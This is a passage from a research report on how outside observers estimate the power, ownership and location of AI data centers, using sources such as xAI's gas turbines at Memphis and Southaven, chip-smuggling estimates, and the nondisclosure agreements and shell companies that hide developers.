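| 14 SMT-130s | 13 MW | 182 MW |
| 1 M35 | 25 MW | 25 MW |
| 4 older TM2500s | 22 MW | 88 MW |
| 8 newer TM2500s | 25 MW | 200 MW |
| All 27 | | 495 MW |

If xAI kept two of the 25 MW turbines in reserve, the plant could supply 445 MW. The ratings are uncertain too. In September 2025 xAI's consultants told the state regulator that the first 18 turbines would produce 400.5 MW, but by the complaint's ratings those 18 could produce no more than 360 MW. Both figures could be correct, because a gas turbine's output depends on the air temperature and on how the operator runs it.

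Backup generators are becoming a worse guide to power capacity at the largest AI sites, where Epoch AI increasingly finds backup capacity well below peak load. Cost is probably one reason, since fully backing up a 1 GW facility would take 334 generators of 3 MW each. Full backup is also less valuable for training than for a bank's computers, because developers save a training run's progress at intervals and can resume from the last saved copy after a power cut. They may back up only the cooling pumps, storage and network equipment, or rely partly on batteries and on-site power plants. If a 1 GW site had 300 MW of backup, an analyst who inferred its power from its generators would underestimate it by more than two-thirds.

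### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

xAI opened Colossus 1 in 2024 partly on power from gas turbines, and Fortune (2025) reports that it had not applied for an air permit first. Local groups objected almost immediately. The *Letter from Memphis coalition to SCHD* (2024), sent that August to the Shelby County Health Department, questioned whether the turbines could qualify as "nonroad engines", which the Clean Air Act does not treat as stationary sources of pollution.

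xAI later applied for a permit covering 15 turbines. On March 31, 2025, a plane photographed 35 at the site. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents the NAACP, had arranged the flight with SouthWings, a group of volunteer pilots. According to SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, the city's mayor responded that only 15 were running.

The photographs couldn't settle that question, so SELC arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, which showed more than 30 turbines running. Willison (2025), citing The Guardian, gives the number as 33. Thermal images of turbines are much better evidence of activity than thermal images of a data center's roof, because exhaust makes a running turbine's stack far hotter than an idle one's. But the images can't show how much power each turbine was generating, or whether it was running the day before.

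xAI's defenders argued that the turbines didn't need permits yet. Officials said that an exemption allowed temporary sources to operate for up to 364 days. An SELC attorney replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that, in any case, more than 364 days had passed.

On July 2, 2025, the county issued xAI a permit for 15 turbines. Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reports that the Southern Environmental Law Center's thermal images from the day before showed 24 on site, so someone who relied on the permit would have missed nine. The permit required xAI to record every startup and shutdown of the 15 permitted turbines, but not of the other nine.

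The mismatch did not last. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from October 19 and concluded that xAI was keeping to its limit. By then, multiplying the permitted number of turbines by their rating would have overestimated the power from those on site.

### Across the state line in Southaven

Early permitting documents suggested that xAI would also install turbines in Memphis for its second data center there, Colossus 2. In May 2025, SELC (2025) released a document in which xAI's consultants described how they would model the site's pollution, although xAI had not applied for a permit. That August, xAI instead began installing turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from the data center. Epoch AI called this an unusual choice, "possibly to get faster approval", according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

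Approval was fast. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI wrote to Mississippi's environmental regulator on July 25, 2025 and received a two-paragraph answer four days later. The regulator considered the turbines exempt because they were "mobile", each sitting on a trailer, and "temporary", each staying for less than 12 months.

As a result, there was no permit file for these turbines and no public comment period. Outsiders had to reconstruct the fleet from aerial photographs and from emails between xAI's consultants and the regulator. The counts at the two sites changed quickly:

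| Site | Date | Evidence | Turbines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis | March 31, 2025 | Aerial photographs | 35 on site |
| Memphis | April 2025 | Thermal images | More than 30 running |
| Memphis | July 1, 2025 | Thermal images | 24 on site |
| Memphis | July 2, 2025 | County permit | 15 permitted |
| Memphis | October 19, 2025 | Satellite image | 12 visible |
| Southaven | October 31, 2025 | Aerial and thermal images | 18 on site, at least 9 running |
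| Southaven | January 3, 2026 | Aerial images | 27 on site |
| Southaven | March 11, 2026 | State permit | 41 permitted, in a different fleet |
| Southaven | April 14, 2026 | Satellite image | 33 on site |
| Southaven | Mid-May 2026 | Court filings | 57 |

The thermal image from October 31 was detailed enough to identify the running turbines as five SMT-130s and four TM2500s. By the complaint's ratings, those nine could supply at most 165 MW, less than half of what the 18 could produce together. Five days later, xAI's consultants described the turbines as operating. Both accounts could be true, because a plant doesn't need to run every turbine at once. (More turbines may also have been running than the image revealed.)

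In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restated its position that such turbines need a state permit before they run. Nearly two weeks later, a thermal drone filmed turbines running without permits at Southaven, according to Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules*. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds Floodlight, says there were more than a dozen and that Mississippi regulators had not enforced the EPA's ruling.

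The permit that Mississippi issued in March 2026 was for 41 new turbines, not the 27 already on site. The brief puts the new turbines' emissions of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, at almost 425 tons a year, while the existing ones could emit about 1,733 tons. The new turbines would emit about a quarter as much because they would have better pollution controls. Tons of pollution are therefore a poor measure of generating capacity, and an analyst who relied on them would wrongly conclude that the new set of turbines was the smaller one.

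### The lawsuit over the Southaven turbines

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14, 2026. It wants the court to stop the turbines until the companies have permits and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In May it asked for an injunction to apply while the case continues.

xAI's main defense is that it relied on the state regulator, which had told it in writing that the turbines were exempt. It also argued that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that the Clean Air Act's provision for lawsuits by private citizens is unconstitutional. In June the Justice Department, Mississippi's governor and the Pentagon's chief AI officer all took xAI's side, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The Justice Department contends that a shutdown would threaten national security because the military uses xAI's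 Grok model.

The NAACP argues that the trailer-mounted turbines are stationary under a federal definition, which covers any turbine that doesn't move while it works, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". It adds in the complaint that these turbines sit on concrete pads, with gas lines and at least ten transformers around them. None of Mississippi's 15 exemptions depends on how long the equipment stays, so none applies just because the turbines are "temporary".

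The court has so far sided with the NAACP on the main legal questions. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that on October 19 the court refused the Justice Department's request to end the case. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI its position but held that this did not bind the court. She also held that the turbines were not mobile sources under the rules Mississippi had adopted.

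Her ruling removes much of xAI's defense, but it neither decides whether the company broke the law nor orders it to turn anything off. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a case page by one of the groups representing the NAACP, listed no decision on the injunction in late November. The Justice Department has also tried again to block the suit, asking the court on October 23 to declare that such a suit cannot proceed over the government's objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

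### Plans, partial permits and missing files

Even a complete permit file describes only what a developer intends to build. Epoch AI considers permits one of the most reliable sources on future plans, but those plans can change. In January 2025, for example, Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin. A permit issued before such a pause may still list every generator in the original design.

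Several companies can also apply for permits on a single campus. Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, combines Meta's own buildings, weatherproof tents and space in data centers that other companies run. If each owner files for its own generators, a search under Meta's name will find only some of them. Epoch AI therefore combined turbine permits with land-use maps and images of the cooling equipment to estimate the site's capacity.

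Some places don't publish permits. Practice differs among US local governments and even more among countries, so an analyst who finds no permit online can't conclude that nobody is building. Missing permits matter most for sites where construction hasn't started, because satellite images can't replace them there.

### Faster permits and exemptions

Recent changes in the United States could make permits less useful as early warning. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to look for ways to exempt large data center projects from environmental review. Observers will probably lose little information at most sites, since a data center on private land often needs no federal review. The order matters more for projects on federal land, where the review might be the most detailed public description of the site.

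In September 2025 the EPA announced plans to let developers start building parts of a project that don't pollute, such as concrete pads, before they have an air permit. Outsiders would still eventually get the permit's list of generators, but satellite images might show the foundations first. Under exemptions like Mississippi's, outsiders may never get such a list.

If the Justice Department wins the power to end citizen suits, outsiders could lose another source of information. The NAACP's exhibits include the consultants' emails giving the turbine models and arrival dates, information that no permit for those turbines had made public.

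## Deliveries of transformers, turbines, servers and chips

A developer who avoids a permit still has to bring equipment to the site, and outsiders can use these deliveries in two ways. They can follow particular pieces of equipment to a data center, which can reveal its address, though they often lose track of the equipment along the way. They can also add up all the AI chips that manufacturers have sold, subtract those with a known owner, and try to find out where the rest went. This count covers most of the world's supply but doesn't reveal any addresses.

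### What each kind of equipment reveals

A large power transformer can weigh more than 200 tons, and in recent years buyers have often waited two years or more for one. Relatively few companies make them, including Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and Hyosung. The nameplate gives the transformer's rating in megavolt-amperes (MVA), so a clear photograph of it is enough to calculate the most power it can deliver:

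Power in MW = rating in MVA × power factor

The power factor is the useful share of the power a transformer carries, typically about 0.95 at a data center. Three 100 MVA transformers could therefore supply 285 MW, or 190 MW if one is a spare.

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the largest gas turbines, and a new order can take several years to fill. Smaller turbines on trailers can arrive much faster. The number at xAI's plant in Southaven, for example, rose from 18 to 27 in about two months.

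Server deliveries are the best guide to how much computing a site will do. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a common AI server rack, holds 72 GPUs and draws about 120 kW, so 100 MW of IT power would supply about 830 of them. Many companies assemble AI servers, but most use Nvidia's chips. Each rack costs millions of dollars, so owners have good reason to switch them on quickly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database puts the time from delivery to operation at weeks or months.

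| Equipment | As evidence of power | As evidence of a start date |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | Good for the maximum, if the analyst knows which are spares | Poor, because they may arrive long before the servers |
| Large gas turbines | Good for on-site generation, but they leave out grid power | Poor, because installation is slow |
| Trailer-mounted turbines | Fair, because the fleet can change within weeks | Fairly good, because they often arrive when the site needs power |
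| Server racks | Very good, if the analyst knows the model and the number | Good to within a few months |
| Chips sold to a company | Good for the company's total, poor for any one site | Poor for any one site |

Server deliveries are the most informative but also the hardest to observe, because server racks fit inside an ordinary truck. A transformer delivery is easier to notice, since the truck may need an escort and a special permit from every state it crosses.

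### Where the trail breaks

US customs authorities release the manifests of cargo ships, and data companies sell searchable copies. A manifest usually names the sender and recipient and describes the goods, so it can link a transformer factory in South Korea to a buyer in Ohio. But importers can ask the government to withhold their names, and the named recipient may be a freight forwarder, which arranges transport for others. Manifests for goods that arrive by air or truck aren't public, which is a serious gap because chips often travel by air and many servers come from Mexico by road.

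Domestic shipments leave even fewer records. Permits for oversize loads typically list the carrier, weight, dimensions and route, so a reporter who obtained them from each state could trace a transformer most of the way to a site. A truckload of servers doesn't need such a permit. Manufacturers' financial reports can show how much equipment they have sold but seldom list every customer, and a data center may have bought its equipment through a reseller.

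Customs statistics cover trade by air and road as well, but they group goods under broad codes. Nvidia classifies its servers under 8471.50 and its AI accelerators under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware, which cautions that the codes alone can't separate AI servers from cheap laptops. An analyst can partly overcome this by dividing value by weight. A server with eight H100s might cost $300,000 and weigh 130 kilograms, or about $2,300 per kilogram, several times the figure for an ordinary server.

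National totals are still useful. The Federal Reserve (2026) charts monthly global AI-related imports from January 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that combines customs records with domestic production data. It estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Analysts can also compare the trade records of both countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Part of the gap may have innocent explanations. China generally records where goods were made, so it could count a Malaysian server shipped through Singapore as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia might record it as an export to Singapore.

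Records of individual shipments are more specific but show much less of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than 0.5% of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS also found at least 56 restricted chips in the procurement records of Chinese universities and research institutes. These cost a total of $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would have contained about 440 chips.

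### Following Megaspeed's chips to Malaysia

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is a rare case in which outsiders have figures for both the hardware imported and the hardware found at its destination. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China, cites Bloomberg's reporting on the company. Megaspeed bought from Nvidia and apparently also from Aivres, a server maker. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. The hardware then went to a group of data centers in Malaysia, where Nvidia cataloged servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs.

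Those 86,000 can be traced from the supplier to the data center, but the other 50,000, which Epoch AI estimates at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, can be traced only as far as import. Bloomberg's reporting raises the possibility that they went to China. They could also have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't catalog, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China.

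An outsider with only the import records would have overestimated the capacity of the Malaysian sites by more than half. The discrepancy became clear only because Nvidia had counted the equipment on site, which outsiders usually can't do. Even a supplier's visit may not settle where chips end up. In another case, a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, and Epoch AI still lists the order as alleged smuggling.

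### The Supermicro indictment

The largest smuggling prosecution so far concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. The US Justice Department accuses several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, which sent many of them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the servers the front company ordered at the defendants' direction went there. Epoch AI therefore puts the total value that reached China at $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. No court has yet tested these allegations.

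One piece of evidence was that the front company, according to the indictment, had no capacity to store or use so many servers. Outsiders could check whether other buyers have enough capacity for their purchases. Chips of the generations involved are each rated at roughly 700 to 1,000 watts, and Epoch AI finds that a site typically draws about twice the total rating of its chips. Eighty thousand chips would therefore need about 110 to 160 MW. If a buyer neither owns nor rents space with that much power, the chips are probably going elsewhere.

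Applying the test requires sales records, and the government had them long before the public did. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company well before the indictment made the case public. In mid-2025 the Financial Times reported that Supermicro products were popular on China's black market, but nobody could tell how many had come through this front company.

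Prosecutors can also obtain private messages. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes them as a source of evidence on smuggling to China and Russia. They may show who ordered a shipment and why, but outsiders usually see them only after a case becomes public.

### How much smuggling remains unseen

Epoch AI's list of publicly alleged chip diversions totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The cases range from a college student with six chips to Supermicro employees. The allegations involving Supermicro and Megaspeed make up almost 90% of the total, which would change greatly if either were wrong.

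To estimate the true quantity, Epoch AI first discounts the allegations for doubtful cases, then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks comes to light:

Total smuggled = credible cases ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI's median estimate is 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and its median detection rate is about 25%. This implies that credible cases account for roughly 130,000 of them. The same cases would imply a total of 1.3 million if only 10% of smuggling came to light, or about 165,000 if 80% did. Epoch AI bases its detection rate partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

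Its second estimate multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the average volume per seller, and allows for chips that buyers import directly. This gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Averaging the two methods gives 660,000, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The evidence from sellers is also uncertain. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS warns that the data are patchy and probably unreliable. A seller might advertise chips it hopes to obtain, or two sellers might advertise the same ones.

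The two methods broadly agree, which makes smuggling on the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips fairly plausible. Neither method locates the data centers that now hold the chips.

### Counting every chip

Outsiders can estimate world production of AI chips without finding every buyer, because production depends on a few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, dominates the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates production mainly from chip companies' revenue, prices and statements about shipments. Epoch AI then assigns the chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and reports of large purchases.

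Koopmanschap and Barten use the following breakdown:

| Category | Quantity | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 million | 100% |

They describe these quantities as chips, but the units are probably H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The unit affects how many physical chips the remainder represents. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the computing capacity of an H100, so a million H100-equivalents could be only 435,000 TPUv7s.

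Most of the "other" category isn't secret. It includes smaller cloud companies, national AI projects, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. CoreWeave, the largest of these cloud companies, probably owned more computing capacity than xAI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts xAI's use at that time at 615,000 H100-equivalents, and xAI owned most of what it used. CoreWeave may therefore account for almost a fifth of the category. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest too, leaving on the order of a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for.

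That remainder is a rough upper limit on hidden capacity, provided the total is right and every traced chip is where its owner says it is. But the remaining chips could be in one building or spread across a thousand, and sales figures by company and quarter don't show which. Some could also be sitting unused in warehouses. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating, assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and operation.

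The limit also depends on trusting the known owners. Epoch AI's catalog of data centers covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, so probably more than half has a known owner or category of owner but no published address. If a government persuaded one of the large companies to hide a site, the chips there would count as traced, and the remainder would not include them.

Outsiders also can't infer who uses the chips from who owns them. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but owned very little of the hardware.

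Errors in the total also matter, because the remainder is a small difference between two large numbers. If the true total were 10% higher and the traced amount stayed the same, the part with no named owner would grow by about 45%, from 4.5 million to 6.5 million. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in its treatment of Oracle's chips that had inflated the "other" category by around 1 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for in total.

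Production has since grown quickly. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate held throughout 2026, the 20.2 million would grow to about 53 million by the end of December. Google's chips alone added about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

If the share with no named owner stayed the same, it would come to about 12 million, and the unaccounted million would become 2.6 million, more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2. But the share may have fallen. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and purchases by companies of that size are easier to trace.

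## Code names, shell companies and nondisclosure agreements

Sales records can name a chip's owner without revealing where the chip is. With new construction sites, outsiders can often find the address but not the owner, because the deed names an unfamiliar company and local officials have promised not to say who the developer is. Developers use this secrecy to hide who is building, what they are building, or quantities such as the site's power and water use.

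| Method | Hides who is building | Hides what they are building | Hides power and water use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project code name | Yes | Often | No |
| Single-purpose company | Yes, until someone links it to its parent | Sometimes | No |
| Nondisclosure agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A code name replaces the developer's name in meeting agendas, emails and draft contracts. A single-purpose company, or shell company, buys the land and applies for the permits, so its name appears on the documents that must be public. Developers also set up these companies for ordinary reasons, such as keeping one project's debts separate from the rest of the business. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which officials promise not to reveal what the developer tells them.

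Nondisclosure agreements can hide more than code names or shell companies. Uphaus (2024), in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*, reports that Amazon and other companies signed such agreements with local governments around Fredericksburg, Virginia. The agreements often covered a project's size and its energy and water demands, and sometimes the company's name.

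A developer can keep one of these facts secret after the others become public. Outsiders knew that Google had paid $14 million for 312 acres in Botetourt County, Virginia, apparently for a data center. But when a local news outlet asked for the water contracts, the water authority blacked out how much water the site would use, according to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026). Google had earlier faced a similar dispute in The Dalles.

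### Reasons and objections

Developers usually approach local officials while they are still comparing sites. Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents, told a conference in November 2026 that an NDA stops competing towns from learning which properties a developer is considering. It also keeps the names of possible tenants, the financing and the engineering plans confidential, according to *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026).

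Land prices are another common reason for secrecy, since a farmer who knows that Google wants a field will probably ask for more. But for the largest companies, the savings are small compared with the project's cost. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $3.8 billion for 100 MW. If Google had paid twice as much for its land in Botetourt County, the extra $14 million would have added less than 0.4% to the cost of a 100 MW site. Security is a good reason to withhold floor plans, but a weaker reason to withhold the owner's name.

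Wes Cummins, chief executive of the developer Applied Digital, gives a different reason for NDAs. The company is publicly traded, so a planned campus is inside information, and he says an NDA keeps officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules. He also concedes that the practice "just feels sneaky to people", according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026).

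Residents object that they hear about a project only after officials have negotiated the tax breaks and the use of local power and water. The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), an anti-monopoly group, argues that companies use broad NDAs to limit public input. Public Citizen's *The Secret Data Center Buildout* (2026) links the secrecy to public opposition, which it puts at seven in ten Americans.

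Louisiana's economic development secretary says that without NDAs "our work, frankly, just doesn't happen". Yet West Feliciana Parish, in the same state, attracted a $10 billion data center without them. The parish posted the land appraisals, the water and power agreements and the signed contract on its website. This shows that a very large project can go ahead without an NDA, though other companies might not accept the same terms.

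### How common the agreements are

The best survey of NDAs comes from Virginia, where Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and his student Viktor Newby sent public-records requests to every locality with a proposed or existing data center project. In 25 of 31 localities (81%), there was at least one NDA with a data center company, according to the university's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*.

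Later reports have misreported the 31 as projects (Michigan Public) or officials (Bisnow). A county with ten projects and one NDA counts the same as a county where every project has one, so the share of projects under an NDA could be well below 81%. But the survey could have missed agreements signed by separate bodies, such as industrial development boards.

Newer figures from other states are less systematic. Four of seven major projects in Wisconsin were under NDAs, and some officials knew about them more than a year in advance, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026). In Louisiana, reporters used records requests to find at least 54 NDAs that elected officials had signed since early 2024, including some for projects other than data centers.

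### Linking an alias to an owner

To find out who owns a single-purpose company, an investigator can start with its state registration. Many states don't require the registration to list the owners, but it lists a registered agent, who receives legal papers for the company. A shared agent is weak evidence that two companies have the same owner, since some commercial agents represent thousands of unrelated companies from one address. A shared lawyer or mailing address is somewhat stronger evidence, and a known executive's signature on a deed or permit is stronger still.

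Tax records can also help, because a company that wants a tax break has to make an agreement with a public body, and these agreements often identify the property and the investment. Epoch AI used one in its research on Goodnight, a data center project by the developer Crusoe.

Officials' correspondence can become public despite an NDA, because public-records laws still apply, though many of these laws exempt trade secrets or unfinished negotiations. In Hermantown, Minnesota, an environmental group requested the records on a proposal called "Project Loon" and received hundreds of pages of correspondence between consultants, city staff and elected officials, some of it more than a year old, according to Route Fifty (2025).

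### Project Lightning in Louisiana

In December 2024, Applied Digital signed nondisclosure agreements with members of Louisiana's economic development agency for a project near Boyce, a town of about 1,000 people. The agreements used the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". At least five state senators and the parish assessor signed one. In January 2026, the company signed more with the local development board that was negotiating the deal.

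Delta Forge 1 is a $3.6 billion campus that will draw 300 MW in its first phase. Residents began to hear rumors about the project in late 2025, but officials told them the details were confidential. The board approved the deal on April 23, 2026, in a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May.

The NDAs link the code names to Applied Digital, which was a party to them. The Gulf States Newsroom and Type Investigations obtained copies through records requests. A resident who had known to request the agreements might have identified the developer before the announcement, if the state had released them in time.

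About 17 months passed between the earliest of these NDAs and the announcement. Satellite images would probably have been little help during that time, because crews were still clearing the ground in August 2026. Anyone watching the 300-acre site in free Sentinel-2 images could have seen the clearing begin, but the images couldn't have shown that the land was for Applied Digital or who would use the computers.

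### MZX Tech in Mississippi

xAI owns its power plant in Southaven through a subsidiary, MZX Tech, whose name most people wouldn't recognize. However, the plant's air-quality paperwork linked MZX Tech to an xAI executive, and xAI had written to the state regulator about the turbines in late July 2025.

By about November, according to 404 Media, Epoch AI's public map listed the turbines as xAI's and linked them to Colossus 2. Outsiders therefore identified them within about four months of xAI's letter. The plant was visible from the air for much of that time. Local groups had also been watching xAI closely since its turbines appeared in Memphis, so a less famous company might have gone unidentified for longer.

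### New limits on secrecy

Legislators in more than a dozen states introduced bills to restrict these NDAs, but by August 2026 only Delaware's had passed the legislature, according to Miller (2026), in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*. Business groups opposed many of the bills. The main measures differ in whom they cover:

| Place | Rule or proposal | Status in 2026 |
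|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Bans NDAs that hide large data centers from the public, at every level of government | Signed by the governor |
| Pennsylvania | Bans NDAs between developers and state agencies | Executive order, August 18 |
| Pennsylvania | Would ban NDAs with local governments as well | Cleared a Senate committee around October 1 |
| New Jersey | Would ban NDAs that keep proposed data centers out of public review | Passed the Senate in October |
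| Florida | Allows NDAs, but requires disclosure of development agreements after a 12-month exemption | Became law in May |
| Oklahoma | Requires large electricity customers to report land purchases within 60 days | Passed in May |
| Michigan and Ohio | Would fine violators up to $1,000 | In committee in July |
| Pima County, Arizona | Ends NDAs 90 days before a vote on the project | Local rule |

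Delaware's law passed 20–0 in the Senate and 37–3 in the House, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026). *Legislative Advocacy* (2026), a list of bills updated in mid-September, shows that the governor signed it. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) defines a large data center as one that can use 100 MW or more. If its chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, a site just below that threshold could hold roughly 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, close to the capacity of Colossus 1 in September 2024.

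Pennsylvania's order also directs the state's environmental agency to publish a map of all proposed data centers, according to McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation* (2026). The map may be more useful to outside observers than the ban, because they wouldn't need to know about a project already to request its records. *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development* describes a bill that would extend the ban to local governments.

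A similar effort in New Jersey had stalled by July, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026) reports the Senate's October vote. Minnesota's bill reached the House floor in March, according to the League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements*, but it had also stalled by July.

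Florida's law began as a stronger bill, but the state House removed a ban on NDAs with local governments, according to the Miami Herald's *How Florida aims to protect consumers from data centers. See the details*. Florida Phoenix's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026) confirms that companies can still sign NDAs with state agencies. Even so, a 12-month exemption would often expire before a data center opened, since most take more than a year to plan and build.

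Oklahoma requires customers with a peak load of at least 75 MW to notify a state regulator, the county and the neighbors. That makes it harder to buy land unnoticed, but if the buyer is a single-purpose company, the notice might give only that company's name.

The $1,000 fine in Ohio's bill would hardly deter a company planning a billion-dollar data center, but the bill would also void the NDA. News From The States describes a tougher proposal, under which a company that signs an NDA with an agency could not get a permit or zoning change from that agency. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* covers a Pima County rule that still permits secrecy early on but gives residents three months to respond before a vote.

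Some companies have changed their practices without waiting for a law. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments. Amazon followed in October and OpenAI in November, although OpenAI kept narrow protections for confidential business information. These pledges don't always cover partners and contractors. Saxena notes that an OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

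McGuireWoods, a law firm that advises developers, concludes that code names and secret site selection "are no longer viable strategies". That seems premature, because most of the state bills haven't become law and Pennsylvania's ban doesn't yet cover local governments. In Virginia, it was local governments that signed the NDAs.

### How long secrecy lasts

In the cases above, commercial secrecy delayed identification by a few months to about a year and a half. Much of that delay came before construction, when satellites had little to photograph. Delta Forge 1 was kept secret for 17 months, but outsiders still learned about it roughly a year before it is due to begin operating in mid-2027. The typical delay may be longer, because these cases exclude projects whose owners are still unknown.

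NDAs are a weak way to hide a facility because they bind only the people who sign them. Louisiana officials signed NDAs covering Meta's data center in Richland Parish, but the utility's application for new gas plants was still public. McDonald calls such a project "the worst kept secret ever" because the construction workers "tell the whole town". Hiding a large site's existence would also mean suppressing the utility filings and the gossip, which is more realistic for a government than for a company.

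A site's user can stay secret much longer than its owner. Epoch AI sometimes can't determine who uses a data center even after analyzing it in detail, because AI companies often rent capacity under confidential contracts. The owner usually applies for the permits, so the tenant's name may not appear on any of them.

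## How public investigations combine the evidence

Images, permits and company statements can each mislead, so public investigators collect several kinds of evidence about the same site and compare them.

### Independent and copied sources

Suppose an analyst has four estimates of a site's power, each as accurate as Epoch AI believes its own estimates are. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out when the analyst averages the estimates. For a site estimated at 100 MW, the 80% range narrows from 71–140 MW with one estimate to about 85–118 MW with the average of four.

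If all four estimates come from the same press release, the range is still 71 to 140 MW, although the analyst may feel more certain because the numbers agree. Many sources are partly independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four estimates are only as good as 1.6 independent ones.

Copied figures are common in directories of data centers. DC Hub, a commercial directory, lists OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, at 1,200 MW in its entry *Oracle Stargate Abilene TX*. *Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings* (Raffetto, 2025) had already reported the same total from the developer, Crusoe, so the entry is probably not a separate measurement. DC Hub also lists the campus at 400 MW in a second entry, *Crusoe Energy Crusoe Abilene TX (Stargate/OpenAI)*. A third, *Oracle/OpenAI Stargate Abilene Expansion +600MW*, describes an expansion that OpenAI has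 since dropped. Adding up the three entries gives 2,200 MW, almost twice the planned total.

Researchers can also accidentally check an estimate against figures derived from it. Epoch AI bases its estimate of xAI's chips on its analysis of xAI's data centers, so using the chip estimate to check that analysis would be circular. Epoch AI says it therefore relies only on the independent parts of its ownership data.

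### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

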